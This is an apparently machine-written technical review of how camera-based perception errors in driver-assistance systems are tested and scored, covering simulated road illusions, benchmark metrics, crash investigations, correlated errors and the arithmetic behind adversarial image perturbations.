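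The result is more suggestive for DriveLM, which uses a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) to answer questions about driving scenes. ChatGPT scored the answers. Road damage alone lowered the score by 1.16 points and shadow alone by 0.51, but the two together lowered it by 4.2. If this result holds beyond the 20 video clips used for each pair of conditions, testing road damage and shadow separately greatly underestimates their combined effect.

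Training can narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues took the regions of difficult images that a detector had wrongly focused on or overlooked, and mixed them into the training images. This improved accuracy by 4.23 points on average, compared with 1.24 for other common methods.

### What the illusions did to moving vehicles

Zhang and colleagues then ran two driving systems in closed loop in the simulator. OpenPilot drove five times through each of eight scenes, two from each category, with a speed limit of 45 mph. Each run began 5 to 10 m before the illusion. They counted a run as a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds, the local-road criterion Sato and colleagues had used for their attack.

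In the road-damage scenario, OpenPilot exceeded that limit in 92.31% of frames. In a scene with tyre marks, the car hit a wall. Failures became more common the longer the car drove, which is consistent with early errors changing later images in a closed loop. Road damage had been the mildest category when the researchers scored seven lane detectors on images alone. OpenPilot uses a different network from those detectors, but the contrast is still a reason not to rank hazards by component-level scores.

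The 92.31% failure rate is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report OpenPilot's failure rate on clean roads. They ran each scene in a clean and an altered version and show a picture of a clean run, but without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the 92.31% the damage caused. A car that had only just engaged its steering might drift 0.285 m even on a perfect road. The figure also counts frames, which overlap heavily in time, and the category included only two scenes. *LanEvil* (2024), the preliminary version of the study, had already reported the same result.

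In the test of LMDrive, which drives using a vision-language model, the failure rate was 77.5% with illusions and 11.25% in the baseline without them. It is unclear what these are percentages of, since 11.25% of 40 runs would be 4.5 runs, but the difference is large enough that the illusions almost certainly raised the failure rate.

The team also built four of the routes on a tabletop and drove small robots along them. Overhead lamps produced the shadows, and textured patches represented damaged road. A JetBot that steered with a conventional lane detector completed 32 of 40 trials without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A LIMO robot that used vision-language models completed 23 of 40 without illusions and 4 of 40 with them.

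Chance can't plausibly explain such drops, but it's unclear how far they apply to cars. The JetBot moved at 0.2 m/s and chose only between left, straight and right, twice a second, and the LIMO failed on over 40% of its clean trials. A production car steers far more finely and may recover from errors that sent these robots off course. At 20 m/s, it also travels 10 m in the half second between the JetBot's decisions.

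### Thirty-two perturbations in two simulators

LanEvil++ covers the conditions its creators thought to include. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) started instead from changes other researchers had used to test networks. They found 38 categories in the literature, including noise, blur, weather and colour changes. They discarded those that made the road unrecognisable or took too long to compute, and tested 32 types at five intensities.

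The component-level tests used SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel of a road scene. Its score measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it scored 0.66 on unaltered images. The system-level tests used DAVE-2, a network that steers and controls speed directly from camera images. With unaltered images, it completed all ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Testing each perturbation at five intensities on ten roads took 50 drives per simulator.

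| Perturbation | SegFormer overlap | Completed drives, Udacity | Completed drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Altered contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

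Impulse noise ruined the pixel labels but barely affected the driving, while snow had the opposite effect in Udacity. A claim of robustness to snow therefore means little unless it names the network and the task. Because the two networks do different jobs, the comparison doesn't show that labeling errors have no effect on driving.

The results also differ sharply between the two simulators, although DAVE-2 drove in both. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is probably due to vehicle dynamics, since Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly according to its commands. They also trained a separate copy of the network for each simulator, so differences in the training images could have contributed.

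The paper's abstract states that every category exposed robustness problems, which is only loosely true. Zigzag lines made the steering less smooth, but they caused no failed drives in either simulator and left SegFormer's score unchanged.

A second experiment tested whether artificial perturbations can prepare a network for conditions it was not trained on. The researchers briefly trained DAVE-2 further on perturbed images, then had it drive in simulated weather that the extra training did not include. Its success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. In ordinary conditions on the same test roads, it rose from 64% to 78%. The paper reports a rise from 5% to 85% in dark, overcast conditions, but it lists only seven failed drives before the extra training, so the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%.

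These gains are substantial and suggest that training images do not need to look realistic to be useful. However, the improved network left the road on six of its foggy drives, and its steering became less steady in most conditions.

### How many failure-free miles are enough

If engineers can't list every dangerous condition, they might simply drive until they are confident that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is

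(1 − p)^N.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that remains credible at 95% confidence. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the result is

p ≈ 3/N.

If each mile counts as a trial, a bound of one failure per 100 million miles requires about 300 million miles without a failure. A thousand test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need six years to drive that far. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474 million miles.

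The calculation applies to one fixed system, so miles driven before a network is retrained count only if the engineers can argue that the change didn't matter. The trials must also be independent, so 10,000 passes through the same well-marked junction don't count as 10,000 trials. Datasets can also lack independence. Abrecht and colleagues describe how near-identical frames from one recording can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the results unreliable.

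The bound also assumes that future driving has the same mix of conditions as the test. If a condition occurs on one mile in 10,000, the cars encounter it for 30,000 miles in a 300-million-mile test. The absence of failures in those miles shows only that the failure rate within that condition is below about one per 10,000 miles. If the system goes on sale in a region where the condition occurs on one mile in 100, it could still fail as often as once every million miles, which is 100 times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

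Engineers often try to get around these numbers by measuring coverage. They divide the operational design domain into categories, such as types of road and weather, and check that the tests include each one. This reveals gaps in the categories they have listed, but the number of combinations grows quickly. LanEvil++ has 5 types of scene, 9 types of lane line, 12 kinds of weather and 9 types of road, which make 4,860 combinations even without illusions. Some of these are impossible, but 94 scenes can cover less than 2% of the total.

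Filling every cell would still leave gaps, because each cell contains an enormous variety of images. "Shadow on the road" is one category, yet across LanEvil++ the average loss of accuracy was more than seven times as large at the highest severity as at the lowest. The categories are also human descriptions, while a network responds to pixels. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that a gap between the data and the world will always remain. They recommend watching for new conditions after release and arguing explicitly that the remaining risk is acceptable. Coverage counts can support that argument only for conditions that someone thought to list.

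### The Mountain View crash

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. The car moved left into a gore area, the paved wedge between the main lanes and a left exit ramp, and struck the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, a 38-year-old man, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), gives the probable cause in two parts: Autopilot steered into the gore because of "system limitations", and the driver did not respond.

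The evidence about what the car perceived is incomplete. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the car's log shows that the automatic steering turned left about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the impact, but not why. The Almanac reports that faded paint may have been responsible, but that NTSB staff couldn't be sure because the crash had damaged the car's computer too badly for them to recover the video. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* lists faded lane lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras and a vehicle ahead as the likely explanation. If this is right, the crash is an example of ordinary conditions that were dangerous in combination.

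Statements from Tesla's side support this. In testimony quoted by the AI Incident Database, a Tesla engineer said that the system follows lane lines when they are clearly marked. The company's lawyers, who had a reason to emphasise the state of the road, described the line at the site as "faded and nearly obliterated". Plausibly, the software lost the line beside the car and used the next visible one, on the far side of the gore. The midpoint between the detected lines would then have shifted left, and further left as the gore widened. That would explain the steering, but without the video it remains a guess.

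The findings about the driver are firmer. The NTSB attributed the driver's lack of response to distraction, likely from a game on a mobile phone, and to overreliance on Autopilot. It added that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver made inattention easier. The impact came 5.9 seconds after the steering input, more than twice the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow for a driver to react. An attentive driver would probably have had time to correct the car's course after the perception error.

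The barrier affected how badly the driver was hurt but did not cause the vehicle to leave its lane. A crash attenuator, which absorbs the energy of an impact, stood in front of the concrete, but an earlier collision had wrecked it. The NTSB blamed the California Highway Patrol for failing to report that damage and the state transport department for systemic problems in making timely repairs.

### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

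The clearest recent case about perception is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays the news site Electrek, the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view.

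In July 2026 NHTSA demanded records connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had announced in 2021 that it was removing forward radar from two models, and NHTSA thinks the document may show that the company knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone. The investigation had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. We can't calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes without knowing how many miles were driven in similar conditions, but the crashes do identify triggering conditions that any camera-based system will encounter.

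In other cases, perception is only one possible cause. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and entering oncoming lanes, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). A car might run a red light because it failed to detect the signal, or because it detected it but planned badly.

NHTSA is also investigating OpenPilot and its maker, comma.ai, over five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. Those crashes point to possible missed obstacles or late braking more than to lane errors.

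A fatal crash in New Jersey looks more like the Mountain View crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man, and that the company's data shows driver assistance was engaged. Redactions in the published data leave the cause unclear, so the crash can't yet count as evidence of a perception error.

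## How assumptions in training, scoring and error models hide large errors

Even with good data, engineers can overlook a large error because the measures they use to train and judge a perception system rest on assumptions that can hide it. The four most important here are that a low average error means a safe car, that benchmark scores reflect how well the car drives, that errors in successive frames are independent, and that the software planning the car's movements tolerates any errors that still earn a good score.

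### What an average error leaves out

Suppose a lane-keeping system processes 10,000 frames, a little over eight minutes of driving at 20 frames a second. Its estimate of the car's offset is wrong by 5 cm in every frame except 20 consecutive ones, when it is wrong by 1.5 m, always to the same side. The mean error is

(9,980 × 0.05 m + 20 × 1.5 m) / 10,000 = 0.053 m.

The average error of 5.3 cm is small compared with the 73.5 cm of free space on each side of the car, but it hides bad frames that last a full second. In the simple steering model, any constant error above 1.16 m can carry a car out of a highway lane in that time.

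A system that was wrong by 6 cm in every frame would have a worse average and would never leave its lane. Other common summaries of the error help only partly:

| Errors over 10,000 frames | Mean | Root mean square | 99th percentile | Largest | Highway lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm in every frame | 6.0 cm | 6.0 cm | 6 cm | 6 cm | Stays in |
| 5 cm, plus 20 scattered errors of 1.5 m | 5.3 cm | 8.4 cm | 5 cm | 150 cm | Stays in |
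| 5 cm, plus 20 consecutive errors of 1.5 m | 5.3 cm | 8.4 cm | 5 cm | 150 cm | Can leave |

The root mean square gives large errors more weight, so it ranks the steady system first. But none of the four figures depends on the order of the frames, so all four are the same whether the errors are scattered or consecutive. The order matters because 20 bad frames in a row can take the car over the line, while a single bad frame barely moves it.

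The same arithmetic applies to training. Cutting the ordinary error from 5 cm to 4.5 cm would lower the mean by 0.50 cm, while removing the bad second would lower it by only 0.29 cm. Training that minimises the mean absolute error therefore favours small improvements on ordinary frames over removing the bad second. With squared errors, the bad second makes up 64% of the total, so training would put much more weight on removing it, provided that the training set contains such a second.

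Summaries of the car's true position can mislead too. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which compares driving controllers, reports the mean distance from the lane centre but adds the smallest clearance during each run,

c = ½(w − w_v) − |e_y|,

where w is the lane width, w_v the vehicle width and e_y the distance from the centre. If c is negative at any moment, the car has crossed the line. The lane-keeping check in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) is much more lenient. A drive fails only if the car stays more than 0.5 m from the centreline for 2 seconds without a break, leaving out time spent in intersections. In the simple steering model, the bad second pushes the car about 0.95 m off centre, but it spends only about 1.2 seconds beyond 0.5 m. It would cross the highway line and pass the check.

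### The 20-pixel and 85% rules

The standard scores for lane detectors come from the 2017 TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Accuracy is the share of sampled points on a true lane line where the detected line lies within 20 pixels. A detected line counts as correct if its accuracy is above 85%. Precision is the share of detected lines that are correct, recall is the share of true lines that the detector finds, and the F1 score combines them as

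F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Some other datasets compare areas instead of points. Software draws the true and detected lines 30 pixels wide, then divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The detection usually counts as correct if the result is above 0.5, and Wu and colleagues describe the F1 score based on this rule as the most commonly used. *GFSR* (2026) still uses it as the main measure and also uses a stricter threshold of 0.75. Parallel lines can be up to 10 pixels apart at a threshold of 0.5, and up to about 4 pixels apart at 0.75.

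Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified the 20-pixel and 85% limits. A 20-pixel error corresponds to a larger sideways distance farther down the road. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (an illustrative value), it is 0.2 m at 10 m ahead and 1 m at 50 m. If a detector shifted both lines by just under 20 pixels throughout the image, its accuracy would be 100%, but the lane would appear rotated by about 1.1°. In the simple steering model with K = 1, a lasting heading error of that size leaves a car at 20 m/s about 0.4 m off centre. The car would still be inside a highway lane, but would exceed the 0.285 m available on a local road.

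The 85% rule lets nearly 15% of a line's points be wrong by any amount, even if they are the points nearest the car, which matter most for steering. Sato and Chen also argue that the limits can be too strict, since a car can stay centred despite errors of more than 20 pixels if the detected lines run parallel to the true ones. This is true only if the errors in the left and right lines roughly cancel, because the car follows the midpoint between them.

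They also object that the scores treat all lines in view alike. A detector's score drops equally whether it misses the far line of the neighbouring lane, which doesn't affect the car, or the car's own left line. In the second case, the software may mistake the next line over for the missing one and steer left.

### Sato and Chen's test, and a problem with its sign

To compare these scores with driving, Sato and Chen designed two metrics based on lateral deviation. The main one is the largest deviation during one second of closed-loop driving. Redrawing the recorded frames as the simulated car drifts takes too much computation to repeat throughout training, so the second metric needs only one frame. The car follows the detector's output for one step and the true lane centre after that, and the metric is

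(1/T_p) max |L̃_t − C_t| for 1 ≤ t ≤ T_p,

where L̃_t is the simulated sideways position, C_t is the lane centre and T_p is the number of steps.

Sato and Chen tested one detector of each of the four designs: SCNN (segmentation), UltraFast (row-wise), PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) and LaneATT (anchor-based). All four were trained on TuSimple images. Sato and Chen labelled 2,000 frames from 100 one-second clips of real driving, and connected each detector to OpenPilot's steering controller and a simulated Toyota RAV4. They then repeated the runs with a 36 m dirty road patch added to the images, starting 7 m ahead of the car.

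| Detector | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy | F1 | Deviation, attack | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 m | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 m | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| UltraFast | 0.18 m | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.58 m | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 m | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.38 m | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| LaneATT | 0.21 m | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.72 m | 0.51 | 0.14 |

For each detector, Sato and Chen calculated the correlation r between its score and the car's deviation. Without an attack, r was between −0.55 and −0.65 for both accuracy and F1. They describe this as a strongly negative relationship and conclude that recent gains in the usual scores may have made driving worse.

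The sign appears to support the opposite conclusion. Deviation is a distance in metres, so larger is worse, while higher accuracy is better. A negative correlation therefore means that the car strayed less when the detector scored better, as expected of a useful score. Sato and Chen's reading would be right if they had first reversed the sign of the deviation, but they don't mention doing so, and their other results suggest they didn't. The single-frame metric, for which larger is also worse, correlates positively with deviation (0.38 to 0.93 without an attack). So does the plain distance between the detected and true lines (0.17 to 0.71).

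If the correlations are read literally, the usual scores explain between 30% and 42% of the variation in deviation (the square of r) in ordinary scenes, which makes them moderately useful. The same problem undermines the search for better thresholds, which looked for the most positive correlation with F1. On this reading, that selects the thresholds that predict driving least well, so the search can't show that adjusting the thresholds is futile.

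Other parts of the study better support their criticism. In ordinary scenes, PolyLaneNet's F1 score of 0.50 was far below SCNN's 0.84, yet the car drove equally well with either. Under attack, PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score of the four detectors but also the smallest deviation. The correlations also weakened under attack, ranging from −0.28 to 0.08, and five of the eight were statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the scores were least informative in the runs with the largest errors.

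Sato and Chen also trained the detectors further on 100 other clips from the same source as the test clips. Under attack, PolyLaneNet's accuracy then rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and its F1 from 0.13 to 0.33. The car's deviation also rose, from 0.38 m to 0.54 m, so anyone choosing between the two versions by either score would have picked the one that drove worse.

The single-frame metric did much better under attack, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The two metrics agree partly because they use the same controller and vehicle model, and because the single-frame test starts from wherever the attack has already pushed the car. The single-frame metric is still a practical improvement because engineers can calculate it during training.

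Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, found that the detector that looked most robust by the usual scores was the least robust when it steered the car. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car more than 0.735 m within 2.5 seconds.

### Later tests of whether scores predict driving

Researchers had doubts about recorded tests before this work. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment with 45 driving networks in which even the best scores on recorded data only loosely predicted closed-loop driving. Most of the newer evidence is about object detectors and planners (software that chooses the car's path and speed) rather than lane detectors.

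In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the usual scores. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and connected each of the 16 versions to the same planner in the CARLA simulator. With each version, the simulated car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

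| Score | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Average precision summarises how well a detector finds objects without inventing others. The nuScenes Detection Score, which *nuScenes* (2019) introduced with a large driving dataset, combines it with measures of how accurately the detector describes the objects it finds:

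NDS = (1/10)[5 mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, mTP))].

Here mAP is the mean average precision over ten object classes and four matching distances, and the mTP terms are the mean errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and other attributes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the matching distances as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m between the predicted and true centres. An average position error of 0.2 m lowers the score by only 0.02. Objects that returned no lidar or radar signal don't count.

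Surprisingly, the two scores based on the planned path did worse than average precision, even though they measure something closer to driving. Giving nearby objects more weight helped for collisions and raised the correlation of average precision to 0.955. Still, the study favours the usual scores in two ways. It includes half-trained detectors, which makes the differences in quality larger and easier to detect. It also calculates the scores from the drives themselves, so the detectors faced the same scenes in both comparisons, which an ordinary recorded benchmark can't guarantee.

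Results for planners are more mixed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners tested both on recordings and in closed loop. For seven planners, it reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between average path error and closed-loop driving score. Recalculating the correlation from its listed results gives about −0.14. A negative correlation is expected, since a larger error should mean worse driving, but with only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

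A combined score that includes collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route did far better: its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight planners. But the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving, so a metric can predict it well without predicting safety. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision component only 0.45. SafeDrive, which had the best results on collisions and staying on the road, came third of eight on the recordings and fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution.

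*iPad* (2025) reports a more worrying result for saved versions of a single planner. Versions that avoided collisions better in recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed loop. A higher collision score is better here, so the negative correlation is a bad result. The paper suggests this happens because recorded drivers can't react to the car as real drivers do.

The results of these studies conflict less than they seem to. Schreier and colleagues compared detectors of very different quality, while iPad's versions all came from late in training, when they probably differed little. The usual scores can distinguish a poor detector from a good one, but they may not help engineers close to release, who have to choose between good ones. All these correlations also concern average driving performance, so a detector with one rare, catastrophic weakness could have little effect on any of them.

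Some researchers have built safety into the score. *LSM* (2024) points out that pixel-based benchmarks lack the car's speed and size, which are needed to judge whether a lane error is dangerous. *EPSM* (2025) adapts LSM's lane score, which combines detection range, sideways error and, when the sideways error is large, the speed of a possible collision with oncoming traffic. But it averages the sideways error over near and far parts of the lane, so small errors farther away can still hide a large error close to the car.

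Average precision is calculated over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular frame failed. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore counts a frame as a failure if the geometric error, averaged across the matched lanes within 25 m, exceeds 0.5 m. If the car's own lane had an error of 1.2 m and two neighbouring lanes had 0.1 m each, the average would be 0.47 m and the frame would pass.

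### Errors that last from frame to frame

Suppose a detector misses the lane line in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that ten particular frames in a row are all misses is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Now keep the overall rate at 1%, but let each miss have a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The chance becomes

0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4%. At 20 frames a second, a run of at least ten misses would begin about once every two minutes, compared with once in about 160 billion years if the misses were independent. A benchmark that scores each frame separately would rate the two detectors the same.

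Real errors last for many frames because their causes, such as a tar seam, stay in view. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes a case from recorded traffic in which the detector BEVFusion failed to report a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. Avoiding the vehicle would have required braking at up to 2.4 m/s². Even if the detector had a 50% chance of missing the vehicle in each frame, the probability of 160 independent misses in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁸.

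In the other example, the tracking software AB3DMOT reported a phantom object 20 to 25 m ahead for 19 seconds. The needless braking would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The tracker's memory may have prolonged this error. The examples don't show how common such long errors are, but they are very hard to reconcile with the assumption that errors are independent. The paper also found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for dangerous braking or steering demands, so a score that counts every error equally depends mostly on harmless ones.

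Assuming that errors are independent also makes averaging look more effective than it is. If the random errors in the estimated offset have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, averaging 20 frames with independent errors reduces it to 0.067 m. If errors in adjacent frames have a correlation of 0.9, and this correlation is multiplied by 0.9 for each further frame of separation, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to about 0.22 m. Averaging would not reduce a constant bias.

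An engineer who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will therefore be overconfident. If the errors are normally distributed, the engineer would expect the averaged estimate to be wrong by more than 0.285 m about 1 time in 50,000, but the true rate is about 1 in 5. The standard Kalman filter, a common method of combining successive measurements, has the same weakness because it treats measurement errors as independent from one step to the next. Its reported uncertainty can shrink steadily while the estimate remains wrong.

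### Gaussian noise

Many error models also assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), in which very large values are almost impossible. In the 10,000-frame example, a Gaussian centred on zero with the same root mean square error of 8.4 cm would give an error of 1.5 m or more a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹ per frame, but one frame in 500 actually has an error that large. Simulated Gaussian noise would never produce the bad second, so a car could pass every test that uses such noise and still be unprepared for errors of that size.

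*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such models imitate a real object detector, DETR3D, on the nuScenes dataset. The simplest model used the same Gaussian noise in every scene and dropped objects at random at the detector's average rate. Others used a network to adjust the noise to each object's position, visibility and other properties. The paper's own model, also called EMPERROR, processes all the objects and the map together and can also produce false detections. The table gives the distance between each model's error curves and the detector's, so lower is better.

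| Error model | Precision | Position error | Orientation error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Gaussian noise everywhere | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Gaussian noise adjusted to each object | 0.061 | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

Most of the improvement in the position, orientation and velocity errors came from letting the noise depend on the object while keeping it Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution, which allows more extreme values, had mixed effects. This suggests that the worst mistake is to treat errors as unrelated to the scene. But the comparison uses average errors, so it is a weak test of how well any of the models reproduces the rarest and largest ones. EMPERROR also generates detections for one moment at a time, so it doesn't model how errors persist over time.

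### Good scores that still lead to collisions

Even if a score predicts driving performance well on average, a planner may fail badly on errors that barely change the score. Two studies searched for such errors by changing the list of detected objects that the planner receives, without altering a camera image or an object in the scene. Their results therefore show which errors would be dangerous, but not whether an attacker could cause them.

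*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for the highest-scoring perception output that still made a simulated car crash. The search could shift or rotate any detected vehicle, or remove it from a frame. It first hid each vehicle for the whole run to find those whose absence caused a collision, then found the shortest gap in detection that still caused one. It then restored missing detections at random, added small position and orientation errors, and kept a change if the score rose and the car still crashed.

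They ran the search on two planners in five scenarios in CARLA. One planner chose a path by optimisation, and the other followed a lane and adjusted its speed to the traffic. For one set of searches, they added a penalty for the longest unbroken gap in detection to the nuScenes score, because a tracker can bridge short gaps. These searches gave the following results:

| Scenario | Missed detections | Mean position error | nuScenes score |
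|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
| Overtaking | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Left turn | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and an average position error of 12 cm were enough to cause a collision. The average is misleading here too, because the search concentrated the errors when the car was close to another vehicle. In some cases it shifted a vehicle's reported position a little further in each frame, which made the tracker's estimate drift away from the true position. The simplest task, following a vehicle at constant speed, was the hardest to make fail.

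Most of these outputs scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's results on real nuScenes scenes. But high scores were easier to reach than in real traffic, because the simulated scenes were simple and every vehicle was in exactly the right place unless the search moved it.

Sadeghi and colleagues had first adjusted the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. This was a modest test of robustness because, by the 3/N rule, 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The search found failures that the random samples had missed, but that doesn't mean they are common. When the researchers added further random errors to the outputs the search had found, the collisions soon disappeared while the scores stayed fairly high, so the dangerous outputs were isolated cases surrounded by harmless ones. Sadeghi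 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the total probability of these outputs.

Hanselmann and colleagues made the search more realistic by using EMPERROR to generate the errors in real nuScenes scenes. EMPERROR's hidden variables determine the pattern of errors. The search adjusted these variables to bring the planned path closer to another object, but could move each one only a limited number of standard deviations from its mean. The planner had learned to imitate human driving. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planned path collided with another object within 3 seconds.

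| Imitated detector | Real detections | Typical EMPERROR output | Worst found within 1 standard deviation | Worst found within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 6.28% |

The paper's headline increase of up to 85% is the rise from 3.36% to 6.20% for BEVFormer, which means the search caused collisions in fewer than 3 additional scenes per 100. This increase compares a typical output with the worst of up to five 100-step searches, so it doesn't measure the added risk on the road.

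The errors behind these collisions were not unusually large, and for DETR3D they were about the same size as the detector's ordinary errors or smaller. This is good evidence that a planner's safety depends on which errors occur as well as how large they are. But the planner was simple and already collided in more than 3% of scenes when given real detections, and no car drove the planned paths. In closed loop, a planner might correct a bad plan as soon as the next detections arrived.

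Most of the extra collisions came from sudden braking or acceleration, for example in stationary traffic. Both studies left the lane geometry correct, so they don't show how easily similar searches could find lane errors that score well but still steer a car over the line.

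## How a small adversarial perturbation produces a large error

Sadeghi, Hanselmann and their colleagues changed the list of detected objects directly. An attacker who can change only the image needs the network to turn a small change there into a large error in the output. Networks often do this because an image contains many numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can push the output in the same direction.

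### The largest error within a budget

Let f(x) be the output of a perception network for an image x, such as the car's estimated offset. The image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, and a perturbation δ adds a small amount δ_i to each. The attacker's problem is to

maximise |f(x + δ) − f(x)| subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Cameras usually store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1 lets each value change by up to one brightness step, which is too faint for a person to notice.

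Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, which sort images into categories, so an attack either changes the category or fails. When the output is a number, researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a success. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) notes that moving a steering output from 1.00 to 0.99 would hardly count, and requires an adversarial perturbation to change the output more than random noise does. For lane keeping, a stricter test is whether the error takes the car over the lane line.

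For small changes, calculus gives an approximate answer. The gradient of f is the list of slopes g_i = ∂f/∂x_i, each of which measures how fast the output changes as one colour value rises. To first order,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ g_i δ_i.

Each δ_i appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them separately, raising a value by ε where its slope is positive and lowering it by ε where the slope is negative. Every term then adds to the total, which is

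ε Σ |g_i|.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many small input changes can add up to a large output change in a linear model, and proposed that real networks are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. The output doesn't have to be very sensitive to any single input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. If changing a value by one brightness step shifts the estimated offset by only 5 micrometres, a budget of 1, which allows a one-step change to every value, can shift the estimate by 0.75 m when all the changes push it in the same direction. In the simple steering model with K = 1, a constant error of that size takes a car out of a highway lane in a little under four seconds.

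### Why random noise does so much less

Random noise can change every value by the same amount, up or down, but its signs have no relation to the slopes, so most of the contributions cancel. The typical (root mean square) change in the output is

ε √(Σ g_i²).

If every slope has the same size g, the chosen perturbation moves the output by εdg and the noise moves it by about εg√d. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the output about √d times as far, or about 388 times for the 224 by 224 image. In the example above, noise would shift the estimated offset by about 2 mm instead of 0.75 m.

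The factor is at most √d, and it is smaller in practice because real slopes are uneven. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the factor for this image is about 310. If only 1% of the values affect the output, it drops to about 39. An attacker has fewer useful pixels to change when a lane detector ignores the sky and the verges.

Random noise that is independent in each frame also averages out over time. Over 2.5 seconds at 20 frames a second, this reduces the error by another factor of about 7. But an attacker who recalculates the perturbation for each frame can keep the error in the same direction throughout.

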